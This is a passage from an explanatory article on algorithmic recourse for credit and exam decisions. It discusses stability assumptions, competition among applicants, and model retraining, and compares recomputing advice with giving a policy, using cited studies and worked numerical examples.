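Keeping the luck fixed overstates how much office hours help the first student, who might well have passed without them. It also treats the student who scored 50 as having no chance of passing. The help would have to add about 12 points to give the student who scored 55 a 90% chance of passing.

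#### What has to stay the same

These calculations assume that luck on the resit comes from the same distribution as before. Plečko and colleagues call their version of this assumption post-recourse stability. It requires variables that the action does not affect to keep their old noise. For variables that it does affect, the permanent part of the noise must stay the same, and the changeable part must be a fresh draw from its original distribution. If resits are more stressful and lower everyone's score by 3 points on average, the assumption fails, and the student's chance drops from 63% to 45%. Practice effects on repeated tests would also violate it, by raising scores.

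The first part of the assumption is hard to reconcile with the trends above. A borrower's rent may rise while she takes a course, even though the course does not affect it.

#### Linking the two attempts by percentile

If the assumption holds, ordinary data are enough to estimate how people with given characteristics do on average after an action, but not how closely one person's second result follows the first. The paper models this link with percentiles. The student who scored 55 was at the 31st percentile of students who did not go to office hours. The method draws many possible percentiles for the second attempt, converts each into a score using the results of students who did go, and counts the passing scores.

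A formula called Frank's copula determines how the two percentiles are related. Kendall's $\tau$ sets the strength of the relationship and is 1 if everyone keeps their percentile and 0 if the two percentiles are unrelated. Ordinary data contain each person only once, so they can't be used to estimate $\tau$, and the method has to try several values. Trying only 0 and 1 could miss the lowest chance of success. In the exam example, the chance of passing is 100% if all the luck carries over and 73% if neither luck nor ability does, but it falls to about 63% in between.

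#### Records from before and after

A lender that records the same people before and after they act can estimate $\tau$ instead of guessing it. Such data include only people the lender refused, and the estimate has to account for this. Plečko and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether Frank's copula and the stability assumption fit the data. If these do not fit, another method predicts each new value from the old value, its old causes and its new causes. Plečko and colleagues prove that, for linear equations with normal noise and enough data, using a person's old noise multiplies the unexplained variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the old and new noise. In the exam example, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the variance falls from 100 to 43.75, as in the calculation above.

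As with the therapy records, hidden reasons for acting, such as a student's determination, would still bias these estimates.

The experiments used data on 10,459 applicants for credit secured on their homes. As expected, individual predictions spread out more as $\tau$ fell from 1 to 0.7. The before-and-after records were simulated. With 500 of them, the test raised few false alarms when the copula was right, and it usually detected that the copula was wrong when everyone's percentile improved on the second attempt. In the latter case, the method without a copula came closest to the true results for 50 test applicants, followed by a regression that ignored people's old values. The copula method did worst, so a lender should run the test before relying on that method.

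### When many people follow the advice

Other applicants may also change the lender's threshold. Suppose a lender makes ten loans a month, and the lowest successful score last month was 70. Eight refused applicants follow the advice they were given and reach 70 or 71. But six new applicants score above 75, which leaves only four loans for the eight.

Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, define recourse reliability as the number of people who reached the old threshold and got the loan, divided by the number who reached it. Here it is $4/8 = 50\%$. They measured it in a simulation of 50 steps, starting with 100 applicants. At each step the 10 highest scorers got a loan and left, and 8 to 12 new people arrived.

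In one version, everyone who acted moved exactly to the advised score. The threshold hardly changed, but reliability fell over time. Reliability was close to zero when each refused applicant had at least about a 50% chance of acting and at least nine newcomers arrived per step. If everyone stops exactly at the old threshold, many people tie for the last loans, and even a tiny rise in the threshold shuts all of them out.

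In another version, applicants could overshoot or undershoot the advised score. When fewer people arrived than there were loans, the threshold fell. People who had reached the old threshold got their loans, but they had worked harder than necessary. The simulated applicants had two random features, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real lenders. Based on the simulations, Fonseca and colleagues recommend that lenders measure reliability and give it to applicants to indicate how uncertain the advice is.

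#### Aiming above the old threshold

In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) looks for advice that accounts for this competition. The lender accepts a fixed share of applicants, 40% in most tests. The method chooses which refused applicants should act and what score each should aim for, and it calculates how their actions would move the threshold. Following advice to reach the old threshold took effort but barely raised anyone's chances compared with doing nothing.

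Higher targets worked better, and a single target for everyone was often more efficient than personal targets. In one test on income data, both approaches got about 51% of the refused applicants accepted, but the average cost was 1.11 with personal targets and 0.61 with a single target. Personal targets reached the highest validity overall, but at a higher cost.

The number of people who act also matters. On German credit data, 31% of refused applicants succeeded when everyone followed the advice, and 21% when half did. Halving the number who act halves the total effort but reduces successes by only about a third, because those who act have fewer rivals.

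With a fixed number of loans, however, each refused applicant who later succeeds displaces someone else. If the lender first refuses 60% of applicants and 31% of those refused later succeed, they displace nearly half of the people who would otherwise have got loans. The objective leaves out both the displaced people and the effort they might make to keep their place. The advice may still be worthwhile if it leads to real improvements, such as better skills, but acceptance rates alone cannot show whether it does.

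Choosing who should act also raises a question of fairness. In a test on the Adult data, the method advised 84% of the eligible men to act but only 67% of the eligible women.

### When the lender retrains its model

So far the scoring formula has stayed the same. If it changes too, the change in a linear score splits into two parts:

$$\beta' \cdot x' - \beta \cdot x = (\beta' - \beta)\cdot x' + \beta \cdot (x' - x).$$

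The first part comes from the lender's new weights $\beta'$, and the second from changes in the person's record. De Toni and colleagues use this split to bound how much a score can change over a given delay, but they do not model why the weights change. The advice may be one reason, because a lender that retrains its model on recent customers will learn from people who followed it.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines recourse as performatively valid if the updated model still accepts everyone whose action was enough for the original model to accept them. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who acted.

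Whether this is likely depends on whether the advice makes people more creditworthy or only makes them look it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. A small version of their model shows what can follow. Suppose a lender predicts creditworthiness as $w$ times a feature $x$. At first the two are equal, with mean 0 and variance 1, so training gives $w = 1$. Applicants then respond by raising $x$ by $s \cdot w$. If their creditworthiness does not change, retraining by least squares gives

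$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + s^2w^2}.$$

With $s = 1$, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.68. With a stronger response of $s = 3$, it goes from 1 to 0.10, then 0.92, then 0.12, then 0.89, and never settles. An applicant who acts while the weight is high may reapply when it is close to zero. If creditworthiness rises by as much as $x$ does, the weight stays at 1 and the advice remains just as useful.

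This model has no constant term. If it had one, the weight would stay at 1, but the retrained model would subtract the gain from everyone's score, which would be no better for the applicant.

A weight that no longer changes when the lender retrains is performatively stable. König and colleagues point out that a stable model also makes recourse performatively valid, although recourse can be valid without one. Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. In practice, retraining also settled when responses were far stronger than their condition allows. Full retraining did fail to settle on a partly synthetic loan dataset when responses were strong, but it always settled within a few rounds on Taiwanese credit card data.

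The stable models predicted creditworthiness better than a model trained once on the original population, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But these experiments assumed that everyone responds according to the same formula, and they used regressions to estimate how features affect each other. They also measured the lender's prediction errors, not how many refused applicants later got a loan.

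### Recomputing the advice or giving a policy

De Toni and colleagues argue against fixing outdated advice by checking and updating it later, because the new action also takes time and the requirements may change again before it is complete. This is a good argument when the action is a degree, which someone can't adjust much after three years, but it is less convincing for actions that people can take in small steps.

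If the lender's limit of £5,000 falls by £100 a month, the borrower who owes £5,600 and repays £300 a month will still be over it when she reapplies after two months, as originally advised. By then her debt is £5,000 and the limit is £4,800. The updated advice is to continue for another month, after which both are £4,700 and she gets the loan. Updating the advice is enough here because she repays faster than the limit falls. If the limit fell by £300 a month, she would stay £600 above it however often she asked for new advice. A forecast of the limit could have shown at the start that she needed three months in the first case and a different plan in the second.

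The alternative is to give her a policy instead of a single action. Medicine uses policies for treatments that depend on how a patient responds. De Toni and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work. Suppose the limit stays at £5,000, she has two months to reach it, and there is a 20% chance of a £500 car repair in the first month. A fixed plan that works whether or not the car breaks down requires her to repay £1,100. Under a policy, she could repay £500 in the first month, then £600 if the car has broken down or £100 if it has not. The policy also works in both cases, and she repays £700 on average.

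A policy needs a model of everything that might happen, and it can become too complicated to follow. A simple one, such as "Repay £300 a month and apply as soon as your debt is below the current limit", is easy to follow but doesn't guarantee that the debt will ever fall below the limit. Updating the advice requires less foresight because it only has to deal with what has happened. The two can also be combined, using a forecast at the start to check whether a plan is realistic and later updates to correct the forecast's errors.

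The lender can also take on some of the risk by promising to apply today's limit for six months to anyone who follows the plan. This protects the borrower from changes to the limit, but not from unexpected expenses such as a car repair. A lender with a fixed number of loans could make this promise only to a limited number of people. The lender will also lose money by keeping the promise if the advice makes applicants look more creditworthy without making them so.
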